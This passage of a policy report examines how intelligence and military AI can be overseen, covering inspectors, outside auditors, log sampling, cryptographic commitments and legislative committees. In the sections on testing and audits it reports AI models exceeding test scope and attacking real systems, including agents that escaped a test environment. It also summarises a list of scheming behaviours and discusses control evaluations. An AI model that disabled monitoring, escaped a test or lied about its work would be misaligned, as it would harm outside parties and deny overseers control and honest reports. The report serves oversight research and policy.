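In 2025 the committee paid particular attention to the foreign intelligence service's use of AI, though it published no separate review of it. Its most relevant finding concerned ordinary software. The service collects communications that cross the Norwegian border by cable. It can store metadata in bulk for up to 18 months, but can store content only for specific targets and with a court's permission. The committee found that the service had been storing the subject lines of emails in bulk as metadata. The committee and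 the service agreed that subject lines are content, so the storage was unlawful. The service had bought software that nobody had tailored to its needs, and the service had too few safeguards to catch the mistake. The committee criticised the service for responding too slowly.

The courts had allowed the service to copy the data and keep the metadata, but a program then put content in the wrong place, which no judge had approved. AI could easily make such errors more common, because a model that sorts messages can misfile some even if nobody wrote a wrong rule.

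The committee also criticised the service for mistakenly running a test on the live collection system instead of on simulated data. The test targeted an email address the service had set up itself and collected nothing, so the committee did not consider the breach serious. Developers of AI tools will often want to test on real data, and the Norwegian case suggests that inspectors should check test systems as well as finished ones.

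### The designs side by side

Few of these bodies seem to publish a count of their technical staff, so the table gives what is known about their expertise.

| Body | Role | What it can see | Do its decisions bind? | Who appoints; who funds | Technical expertise | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: IPCO | Approves and reviews | Documents and systems | Refusals of warrants do | Prime minister; Home Office | Panel of six advisers | Their use of surveillance powers |
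| Netherlands: TIB | Approves | The request, and answers to its questions | Yes | Government, on parliament's nomination; the state budget | Has had one technical member | Military intelligence service |
| Netherlands: CTIVD | Reviews, during and after | Premises and systems | Under the temporary law, and on complaints | Government, on parliament's nomination; prime minister's ministry | No known count | Military intelligence service |
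| Canada: Intelligence Commissioner | Approves | The minister's file | Yes | Cabinet; parliament | No known count | No |
| Canada: NSIRA | Reviews | Everything except cabinet confidences | No | Cabinet; parliament | No known count | National security and intelligence work |
| Germany: Independent Control Council | Approves and reviews | BND premises and systems the BND alone controls | The judges' decisions do | Parliamentary committee; own budget | No known count | No |
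| Australia: IGIS | Reviews | Premises, systems and sworn evidence | No | Governor-general; attorney-general's portfolio | One seconded adviser | Three defence intelligence agencies |
| New Zealand: inspector-general | Reviews | Premises and records | No | Governor-general, on parliament's recommendation; justice budget | No known count | No |
| Norway: EOS Committee | Reviews | Premises and systems, except the most sensitive files | No | Parliament; parliament | One technology expert among its members, plus a technology department | Intelligence and special operations units |

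Approvers can usually refuse permission but see little, while reviewers see a lot but can only make recommendations. The main exception is the Dutch temporary law, which lets the CTIVD, a body with direct access to the systems, stop an operation without waiting for a complaint. This combination of access and power is probably the best in the table for AI that changes while in use, but the CTIVD hasn't had it long enough to show how it will use it.

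### Getting too close to the agencies

Inspectors depend on the agencies to explain their systems, and over time they may come to share the agencies' view of what matters. This worry gets some support from Jessup's third recommendation, in which he urged agencies to engage with policymakers so that AI laws "don't preclude" their activities. It is odd for the office that checks whether agencies obey the law to help them avoid restrictive laws, even though general AI rules may well fit secret work badly.

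IGIS's new performance measures could add to the problem. The office will track what share of its recommendations agencies accept and act on. An inspector-general could raise that share by recommending only what the agencies already wanted to do.

An agency can also cite an overseer's past silence to defend a practice. Norway's Police Security Service, PST, can use covert measures such as wiretaps to prevent crimes as well as to investigate them. Parliament expected preventive use to be very limited, but the EOS Committee found that 91% of the court rulings it examined concerned preventive cases. PST replied that the threat had grown, and that the committee had noted the same trend every year from 2006 to 2013 without criticising it. An inspector who says nothing while a small AI pilot grows may get the same answer when objecting to it after it has become routine.

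Norway bars anyone who has worked in the services from its committee, which protects the committee's independence but excludes many of the people who understand the technology. Britain's panel, by contrast, includes former spies. Fixed terms help protect independence in both cases. The published record also suggests that overseers often avoid becoming too close to the services, since the Norwegian committee and the CTIVD have both publicly found that their services broke the law.

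### When approval becomes routine

Britain's judges refuse few applications for the more intrusive powers. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* presents this as a sign that the authorities prepare applications carefully and the judges review them rigorously. That may be true, but refusals would also be rare if the judges approved applications too readily.

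The Norwegian committee's examination of PST's court cases offers better evidence. The court appoints a security-cleared lawyer to argue for the person under surveillance, who does not know about the case. The lawyer had no objection in 84% of cases, objected to part of the request in 10%, and objected to all of it in 6%. The two sides appealed against only 2% of the decisions. PST won its one appeal, and the lawyers lost all of theirs. PST may have asked only for what the law allowed, but a lawyer who can't speak to the client has little to argue with. A lawyer asked to challenge an AI system's output would have even less, unless someone gave them the system's error rates.

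The number of requests is also a problem. The TIB, a board of three, assessed 4,445 in 2024, or about 18 per working day, and the number rose again in 2025. Its members can ask for more information or a presentation, and can attach remarks to an approval. How often they do so would be a better sign of real scrutiny than the refusal rate, though it would still leave out requests that an agency's lawyers dropped because they expected the TIB to refuse.

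Approvers sometimes refuse. In 2025 Canada's Intelligence Commissioner partly blocked an intelligence operation that might have harmed institutions such as the free press and universities, according to BriefGlance's *Canada's Spy Watchdog Shows Teeth in Record Year of Oversight* (2026). Prior approval works best for judgements like this one, about an operation's purpose and likely effects. It is much harder to judge a model's behaviour from a file.

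### What allies share

Suppose a Norwegian service gives intercepted emails to an ally, which trains a model on them and passes the model to a Dutch service. The Norwegian committee can check whether the Norwegian service was allowed to hand over the emails. The ally's overseer, if it has one, can check the training, and the CTIVD can check how the Dutch service uses the model. If the emails included unlawfully stored subject lines, none of the three overseers could easily discover that a Dutch analyst was acting on output from a model trained on them.

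Secrecy rules between allies make this worse. Services usually share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission, and some have treated overseers as outsiders under that rule. In Norway, the oversight committee has no right to see the foreign service's "particularly sensitive information", which includes the identities of partners' sources and some of their operations abroad. Parliament upheld this exclusion in 2017. The committee gets regular updates on how much material is in this category, and can see the material once it is no longer so sensitive. Germany has a similar weak point, because the BND does not have sole control over a system it runs jointly with an ally.

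Oversight bodies from seven European countries and, since 2025, Canada meet in the Intelligence Oversight Working Group, but they discuss their work at an unclassified level. In 2018, five European bodies, including the Dutch and Norwegian ones, each examined their own service's exchange of data on foreign fighters, then compared what they could without sharing secrets. The same method could work for a shared AI model if each body checked its own service's role.

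A country can also set conditions for its partners. In 2025 the EOS Committee looked at cases in which a foreign partner collects information on Norway's behalf. It said the partner must stop almost immediately when the legal basis ends, and should report any breach to the Norwegian service. The service said improvements were under way. A similar agreement for AI could require an ally to report where the training data came from and when the model changes. The receiving service would still have to trust the ally's report, but its overseer would have a document to check.

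### The gap around military AI

Most of these bodies supervise intelligence agencies, but other parts of the armed forces can gather intelligence too. In 2020 the Dutch army set up a unit that gathered information about society during the pandemic, including about Dutch citizens, without a proper legal basis. The unit was not part of the MIVD, so it fell outside the CTIVD's normal remit. The defence minister halted the unit's work after a newspaper exposed it.

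Norway comes nearer to closing this gap because its law defines the committee's remit by activity, so it covers any public body that does intelligence, surveillance or security work, including army units. In 2025 the committee concluded that military units other than the intelligence service had no legal basis for processing personal data in exercises without people's consent. The defence ministry replied that collecting information from open sources would not normally count as an interference with anyone's rights, though the ministry found it hard to say when it would. The committee warned that AI could turn such collection into an interference, and said it had seen examples in the armed forces that might already count as one.

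Even this remit excludes most of what a targeting system does, because the committee does not normally oversee activities that concern people living outside Norway. A model that marks trucks in a foreign war is therefore largely outside its oversight. In a crisis or war, when the armed forces would be relying on AI the most, the government can also suspend the committee's oversight entirely until parliament decides otherwise, though it must notify parliament at once.

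Canada's approach looks more promising for military AI, because NSIRA's remit already includes the defence department's intelligence work. But a targeting model uses intelligence to guide military action, and a department could argue that NSIRA's authority ends when a commander acts on the output. Legislators could prevent that argument by giving one body the right to examine everything from a system's training data to the decision to strike. That body would need staff who understand weapons and the law of war as well as surveillance, but IGIS, which inspects ten agencies, still relies on one borrowed technical adviser.

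## Testing a secret system with outside experts

An oversight body that is short of technical staff can bring in outside experts as trusted auditors for a single test. It has to get them security clearances, show them material they are never allowed to discuss, and still produce a result it can describe in public.

### Six steps

The model in the earlier example searches intercepted messages and wrongly flags 50 people out of 200 a month. After a year of updates, an overseer wants to know whether it is still as accurate.

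The overseer and the intelligence service first agree in writing on the question and the pass mark. The question must be specific, because if it were only "Is the model accurate?", the service could later choose whichever measure looked best. They could require, for example, that no more than a quarter of the people flagged turn out to be irrelevant, and that the model catches at least nine in ten of the messages an analyst would have wanted to see. To check the second requirement, the auditor has to read messages the model passed over, so the service must keep a sample of those too.

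Next, the government clears the auditor's staff for both the level of secrecy and this programme. Slow vetting has already left Australia's inspector-general short-staffed, so an overseer who starts recruiting after a failure will probably get an answer too late. A pool of experts cleared in advance would help. NSPM-11, the American memorandum of June 2026, ordered officials to start building an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. The White House said the reserve would support federal work on AI, but did not mention overseers.

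The third step is to fix what the auditor can see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Recheck the answers the agency hands over | The agency may hand over only good ones |
| Logs | Pick cases at random and see what analysts did with each | The log may leave cases out |
| The model itself | Feed it new cases and change one detail at a time | The test copy may differ from the one in use |

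An auditor of the message model needs at least its logs, because the question is what happened in real use. With access to the model too, the auditor could find out why it goes wrong, for example by submitting the same message in two dialects.

The test then takes place in a secure facility, on computers with no connection to the outside world or to live systems. Even experienced testers have failed to isolate a test properly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave an Anthropic model a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident and no longer leaves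 the connection on. A classified network has no link to the internet, but it contains other real systems that a model under test could damage.

The auditor writes a full report for the overseer and a public version. In the public version, the auditor states whether the conclusion depends on evidence readers cannot see. The agency may remove secret facts from this version, but it should not be able to change the conclusion or stop the auditor from saying that the agency removed facts.

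Finally, the auditor repeats the test whenever the supplier, the settings or the data change. It should keep its test cases private so that nobody can tune a new version to pass them. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Somebody in government should therefore know about each important change, but the memorandum does not require them to tell an auditor.

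### Testing for deception

Counting errors is not enough to assess a general-purpose model that may behave differently when it is being tested. Pistillo and Stix (2025) proposed tests for such models in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, on behalf of Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Their main concern is "scheming", in which a model pursues goals its users did not intend and hides its aims or abilities.

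One proposal would have American defence and intelligence agencies test for at least eight kinds of scheming. A model might disable its own monitoring, copy itself to another server, underperform on purpose, sabotage a task, secretly report its user to someone else, cheat on a performance measure, gain access to restricted tools, or lie about what it has done. Agencies would also run "control evaluations", in which testers assume the model is hostile and check whether the safeguards around it would hold.

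The tests would start in a controlled setting, then move to realistic ones, beginning with unclassified information and low stakes. A model that showed worrying behaviour would go back to the first stage. As in the six steps above, the agency would write down the results it expects before testing. Pistillo and Stix also suggest that the government could do this without waiting for new rules, by writing the tests into flexible agreements like those the Pentagon signed in mid-2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes. It could then award the larger production contract only if the model passes.

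Apollo runs such tests, so it has an interest in agencies requiring them. But Pistillo and Stix know of no test that can guarantee a model will behave as intended. They compare Apollo's tests to a background check, which can turn up reasons for distrust but cannot prove that someone is trustworthy.

An outside overseer might also score some results differently from the agency. Pistillo and Stix point out that a model that follows its developer's privacy rules can conflict with an agency that wants to use it for gathering intelligence. The agency would count a refusal as a fault, but an overseer might prefer the model to refuse if the surveillance is unlawful. The agency should therefore not be the only one deciding which refusals count as failures.

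### Who can do the testing

An agency's own testers already have clearances, know the work and can use real data, but their careers depend on the agency. NSPM-11 relies mostly on such testers. In the Nguyen and Horowitz assessments, Vinh Nguyen explains that the Biden administration sent frontier models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body, for voluntary testing, whereas the new policy brings testing in-house and makes it a term of the contract. This makes the tests harder for companies to avoid, but it also lets the government keep the results to itself more easily.

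The memorandum's planned test range would presumably let several agencies try models on the same realistic cases. It depends on funding from Congress, and the memorandum doesn't specify who would run it or whether outsiders could use it. The common test methods would matter even without a range, because "95% accurate" means little if every agency measures accuracy differently. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence were to write the methods, for review by two White House officials. The people writing the tests would therefore also run agencies that have to pass them. Nguyen sees the memorandum building a system that includes "independent evaluation", but its text does not require a tester from outside the agencies.

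Government AI institutes are outside the intelligence agencies and armed forces. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. Their staff specialise in frontier models and can compare products from several companies, which an agency's own testers may rarely be able to do. But they work for the same government, ministers can change their priorities, and knowing a commercial model well does not give them access to the secret data and software an agency has built around it.

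National laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have scientists with clearances and powerful classified computers, so they could probably start testing sooner than anyone else outside the agencies. Their independence is more doubtful, because the Energy Department funds them and they do paid work for defence and intelligence customers. Under NSPM-11, the energy secretary must develop AI for national security missions through the department's Genesis Mission, so a laboratory could be testing a system it had helped to build.

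A private evaluator can specialise in finding faults and can refuse to sign a misleading report. But it usually has no legal right of access, and whoever granted access can withdraw it.

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own testers | Low, unless they report outside the programme | Strong on the mission, uneven on frontier models | Best |
| Government AI institute | Outside the agency but inside the government | Strong on frontier models, weaker on military and intelligence work | Needs clearances and the agency's consent |
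| National laboratory | Weak where it builds AI for the same customers | Strong on science and secure computing | Good, but each programme must still admit it |
| Private evaluator | Can be high, but depends on who pays and who can end the access | Often strong on frontier models | Weakest, unless a law or contract guarantees it |

A mixed team would avoid some of these problems. The oversight body could use its legal powers to get the logs and the model, an institute or private evaluator could design the test, and the agency's specialists could explain what a correct answer looks like. The oversight body should hire the testers and receive their report, because otherwise the agency could withhold bad results.

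### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented examples of outsiders reviewing secret evidence about AI come from companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from Anthropic's AI. The private versions of these reports contain material that Anthropic withholds from the public.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk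 would have been discovered.

For this review, published in October, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report. They did not test a model or search its logs, so their position was much like that of an overseer who reads an agency's file. The internal report contained examples missing from the public one, and these made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public cannot check this judgement because the examples are still private. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

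The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six evaluators would work on the company's premises and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. Anthropic could still redact material, and did so in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions, and they listed the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

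Such a notice is useful because its content can differ between reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. Readers who compare the two documents can see that the November findings rest much more on trust. Intelligence overseers could adopt this practice almost unchanged, since disclosing that secret evidence mattered rarely reveals what it was.

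METR also compared Anthropic's private report with the public version. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

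Anthropic's public wording was true if its central estimate was right, but it left an impression that the private report did not support. An agency could do the same by announcing that a tool's error rate is "below 2%" when it is 1.97%. Only someone who has read both the private version and the final public text can catch this. In March, METR (2026) promised to publish a new review of another Anthropic report if changes to the public version materially affected METR's opinion.

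*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, it has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and its people are too close to those they assess. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. The point about authority seems the strongest, at least for secret government work. Canada's review agency, NSIRA, has a statutory right to demand documents, and an evaluator working for NSIRA could rely on that right as well.

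Even with a statute, auditors would have no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced model would try to undermine human control, a problem that *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises about the whole field. Good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. An auditor's verdict therefore rests partly on personal judgement, which outsiders cannot examine if the evidence is secret. With an AI agent on a classified network, even fewer people could notice a bad judgement than at Anthropic.

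### Staff who talk to the auditor

Auditors learn a good deal from employees, so employees need to know what they are allowed to tell auditors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that this was a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

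The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

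OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge between these accounts. Whichever is right, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, as the researchers said they feared. The risk is greater in an intelligence service, where telling a secret to the wrong person can be a crime. The access agreement should therefore name the auditor's staff as authorised recipients, list anything that remains off limits, and let employees speak to the auditors without a manager present.

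### How many cases to check

An auditor with access to the logs can rarely read all of them. If a model gets a share *p* of its cases wrong, a case picked at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such cases are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, that probability has to be 5% or less, which means

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The auditor needs 59 cases if the error rate is 5%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the error rate. The number barely depends on the size of the log, so at a 1% error rate, 299 cases are enough for a log of a hundred thousand messages or a hundred million.

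A clean result is easy to overstate. If the auditor checks 299 cases and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. But a service that runs a million messages a day through the model could still be getting nearly 10,000 of them wrong.

It also helps to sample where errors are likely. If a tenth of the messages are in one dialect, and the model gets 10% of those wrong and everything else right, its overall error rate is 1%. An auditor sampling from the whole log then needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, while one who suspects the dialect and samples only those messages needs 29.

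Random sampling is nearly useless for finding very rare events, however serious they are. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of Anthropic's models' activity for cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which found four incidents. If each incident was in a single record, an auditor picking at random would have had to read about 254 million records for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic instead used a quick automated scan for signs of internet access, which picked out 9.2 million records, and then had its model Claude review them. This is far more practical, but it relies on an AI model to judge the behaviour of AI models, and it can miss whatever the first scan was not designed to detect. An auditor could partly check for such misses by also reading a random sample of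 the records that the scan rejected.

The formula assumes that the auditor picks the cases. Suppose a log holds 10,000 cases, of which 100 are wrong. If the agency supplies 299 cases from the other 9,900, the auditor cannot find an error, even though the sample is the recommended size. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff asked for "typical examples" will naturally choose cases they understand, which are more likely to have gone well.

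An incomplete log causes a less obvious failure. If 80 of the 100 errors never reached the log, perhaps because the software did not save requests that crashed, an auditor who picks records at random has only about a 45% chance of finding an error. Anthropic's first search had a gap of this kind. It found three incidents in roughly 141,000 records but missed a set of records that also involved internet access. The company found that set, which contained the fourth incident, while assembling files METR had requested, before METR had read anything.

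Auditors can look for missing records by comparing the number of log entries with an independent measure of use, such as the system's computing time or the number of requests on the supplier's bill. They can also submit test cases through an ordinary user's account and later check that each one is in the log. If the software loses 5% of records at random, 59 test cases give auditors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The test cases work only if the people who keep the log cannot tell which ones they are.

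### Proving that nobody changed the log

Someone could also alter a log before the audit, but a cryptographic commitment makes this detectable. Each night the service's computer runs the day's log through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the log produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another log with the same one. The service gives the hash to the auditor or publishes it. The auditor later recalculates the hash from the log, and if the two match, the log has not changed since it was hashed.

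The fingerprint does not reveal the log's contents if the service adds a long random number to the log before calculating the fingerprint. Without that number, an outsider could guess a short entry, such as a suspect's name and a date, and check whether the fingerprint matched.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden records is true without revealing anything else about them. For example, a rule might let analysts search for a citizen's name only with a judge's approval. The service commits to its list of searches and its list of approvals. A public program checks that every search has a matching approval, and the service produces a mathematical proof that the program ran on the committed lists and found no exceptions. Anyone can check the proof without learning any of the names.

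The computer scientist Jonathan Frankle and colleagues applied these ideas to American surveillance orders in the 2018 paper *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*. In their design, judges, law enforcement agencies and technology companies publish cryptographic commitments to what they have done, and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their actions are consistent with one another. The courts can also jointly calculate national totals without revealing their individual figures. Several parties record each order separately, so if one of them drops or changes it, their records will no longer match.

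An agency could commit to the file containing the approved AI model. An inspector could then take the fingerprint of the model in use and see at once whether anyone had replaced it. This check requires few resources and would help with models that allies share. Dutch and Norwegian overseers could compare fingerprints to confirm that their services were running the same model, even if neither could tell the other what the model was for.

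It is much harder to prove that a particular answer came from the approved model without showing anyone the model or the question. A zero-knowledge proof of this has to cover every calculation the model made, which can be billions for each word it produces, and creating one has generally taken far more computing than running the model. For most secret systems, a cleared auditor with a fingerprint and access to the log can learn the same thing more easily. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when the person checking cannot have access, such as a member of the public or a foreign overseer.

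Neither method can show that the records were true or complete when the service committed to them. If an analyst runs a search on a system that keeps no log, there is no record for either method to check. If an official misled a judge to get an approval, the proof will still confirm that the approval exists. A proof also depends on the definitions that programmers put into it. When Norway's foreign intelligence service unlawfully stored email subject lines as metadata, its log could have been intact, and a proof that it had kept only "metadata" in bulk would have passed.

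## Informing legislators without exposing operations

The people who can act on an auditor's findings are mostly legislators, but secrets are hard to keep in a parliament of several hundred people. Most parliaments therefore give access to only one or two small committees, and other members have to rely on those committees.

### How a cleared committee works

Suppose a legislative committee wants to know how badly the army's truck detector performs when trucks are under netting. Its staff ask the defence ministry for the test records, and the ministry either sends them or gives a legal reason for refusing. Officials then answer questions at a closed hearing in a room secured against eavesdropping. The committee writes a report, the government marks the passages it thinks too dangerous to publish, and the public gets the rest.

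The rules for each step differ between countries. American and British committee members can see secrets because of the office they hold, but their staff need vetting. Members of Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) need a security clearance themselves. Staff do most of the reading everywhere, because members also have constituents and other committees. A committee without an engineer on its staff will probably not think to ask about netting.

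Control over publication can matter as much as access. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. The US Senate's intelligence committee has more formal freedom to publish. It can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. It has apparently never used this power to override a president.

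Congress can also make law in secret. The classified schedule attached to each year's intelligence act sets the agencies' budgets and has the force of law, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains. Any senator may read the annex that contains it, under the committee's rules. Legislators could use such an annex to put conditions on an AI programme whose existence is secret, though voters would be unable to judge those conditions.

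| Committee | Who chooses the members | Can it demand papers? | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: ISC | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Yes, unless a minister refuses | The prime minister can remove secret passages |
| US: intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | Yes, by subpoena | The committee, or the full chamber if the president objects |
| US: armed services committees | The parties in each chamber | Yes, by subpoena | The committee, but the executive decides what stays classified |
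| Canada: NSICOP | The cabinet | Yes, with listed exceptions | The prime minister can order a revised version |
| Australia: Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) | Parliament, mostly from party leaders' nominees | Yes, except operationally sensitive information | The committee, after ministers check for secrets |
| Germany: Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium (PKGr) | The Bundestag, by vote | Yes, unless the government refuses on set grounds | The committee, but comment on a particular case needs a two-thirds vote |
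| France: Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (DPR) | The two chambers; four committee chairs sit automatically | Within narrow limits | The delegation, which must leave out secrets |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | The presiding officers of the two chambers | The government can refuse to protect the state's safety | The committee, which seldom sees secrets |

### The bar on current operations

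Several of these committees are subject to an ongoing-operations exclusion, a legal bar on examining operations that are under way or planned. Governments wanted the exclusion because they feared that politicians would second-guess operations in progress, and legislators mostly accepted it as a condition of getting any access.

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) asked in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* what this bar means for autonomous cyber weapons, which can break into or damage computer systems without a person approving each attack. They scored six oversight bodies on whether they have a legal right to secret material, can compel evidence, meet in closed session and publish findings, and have a mandate covering military AI and cyber operations.

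| Body | Legal access | Can compel evidence | Closed sessions | Public finding | AI and cyber mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: ISC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the prime minister's review | Covers the National Cyber Force, but not ongoing operations |
| US: intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | Partial |
| India: defence committee | No | No | No | No | No |
| Germany: PKGr | The government must inform it, but can refuse | No | Yes | Limited | No, because the armed forces' cyber units are outside its remit |
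| France: DPR | Yes | Limited | Yes | Limited | Excludes ongoing operations and the orders behind them |
| Australia: PJCIS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covers the signals agency, but not particular operations |

By Malik and colleagues' count, at most one of the six could lawfully be notified today that a weapon has been deployed. They at first took it as good news that five have some access to secrets and can meet in private. But such a notice always concerns a particular operation that is running or about to start, and several of the statutes that grant access to secrets withhold information about such operations. The one possible exception is the pair of US intelligence committees, which would be notified only about covert action, not about operations run by the military. The British and Australian committees are the most clearly barred, although their scores in the table are among the best.

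The researchers scored the bodies themselves, without independent coders. As a check, they had three separate copies of a language model score the same bodies and also answer whether each could lawfully receive material about a current or planned operation. The copies agreed on 30 of 36 answers. Their Fleiss kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.24 on the power to compel evidence. They matched the researchers' scores exactly in 53% of cases and came within one step in 94%. Where they differed, the copies had usually answered "partial" and the researchers "yes". On the added question, all three copies answered yes for the United States, partial for Germany and no for the rest.

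This support is weaker than it looks, because copies of one model have the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement shows that the scoring method gives stable answers, but those answers may still be wrong.

### What the clauses allow

The Australian clause is as strict as Malik and colleagues describe. Section 29(3) of the Intelligence Services Act 2001 bars the committee from reviewing any individual operation, whether past, current or planned, so the committee could not investigate a failed AI operation even years later. The French law is also broad, withholding information about current operations, the government's instructions about them, working methods and exchanges with foreign services.

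The British restriction on examining ongoing operations has more exceptions. Under section 2(3) of the Justice and Security Act 2013, the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can examine an operational matter if it and the prime minister agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation and is of significant national interest. Malik and colleagues discuss this route but leave out two others. The prime minister can ask the ISC to consider a matter, and the ISC can consider information that the agencies volunteer. A British government could therefore notify the ISC of a live deployment without changing the law, but the ISC cannot require it to do so.

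Germany's score for compelling evidence looks wrong. Section 5 of the law on the PKGr lets it demand files and data, enter the services' premises and question their staff, who must answer truthfully. The government can refuse on grounds such as protecting sources or the core of executive responsibility, but it must explain why. Scores from the three copies of the model also differed most in the column for compelling evidence.

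The main finding still holds after these corrections if "able to receive" means "entitled to receive". Outside the United States, none of the committees can count on being told about an autonomous weapon before or while it acts, though some governments could choose to tell them.

Scoring one body per country also omits some of the ways legislators learn about operations. Germany's defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, and the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad. The French constitution requires the government to inform parliament within three days of sending forces into action abroad. It is much less clear whether the deployment and notification rules apply when only software crosses the border.

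The exclusion of current operations should harm oversight of ordinary AI tools less than oversight of cyber weapons. A truck detector is a tool rather than an operation, so a committee can examine its test results, confidence threshold and record of model changes without learning where the army is flying its drones. A ministry might argue that a tool in constant use is always part of a current operation, which would permanently exclude it from oversight. Legislators could prevent this by stating in the statute that the exclusion covers plans, targets and locations, but not the performance of equipment.

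### American deadlines

The United States relies more on deadlines for telling Congress than on exclusions. The deadline depends on whether an operation counts as intelligence work, under Title 50 of the US Code, or as military activity, under Title 10.

| What happens | Who must hear about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances | Normally before it starts |
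| Strike or capture operation against a particular person, generally outside declared war zones (10 U.S.C. 130f) | Defence committees | In writing, within 48 hours |
| Sensitive military cyber operation (10 U.S.C. 395) | Defence committees | In writing, within 48 hours |
| Use of an approved cyber capability as a weapon (10 U.S.C. 396) | Defence committees | In writing, within 48 hours |
| All offensive and significant defensive military cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 484) | Defence committees | A briefing each quarter on the quarter before |

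The defence committees here are the armed services committees and the appropriations committees, which control spending. Of the rules in the table, only the covert action rule normally requires advance notice, but a president who does not give it need only inform the committees "in a timely fashion". Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran in January 1986, and Congress found out in November. If a president tells only the eight leaders, he must let the other committee members see the approval within 180 days or explain why he still cannot.

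Malik and colleagues contrast the 48-hour rule for strikes on individuals with the quarterly briefings for cyber operations. Suppose Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, authorises an autonomous tool on 2 January to disrupt a foreign port's computers. The operation need not appear in a briefing until the quarter ends on 31 March, 88 days later, and it would then appear alongside everything else Cyber Command had done in those three months.

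That is the worst case, because the paper omits sections 395 and 396. Section 395 requires notice within 48 hours if an operation meets two conditions. It must target a country or terrorist group that American forces are not openly fighting, and the military must rate at least one of several risks, such as retaliation or damage to bystanders, as medium or high. Section 396 applies if the tool counts as a weapon. A tool that shuts down a port would probably fall under at least one of these sections.

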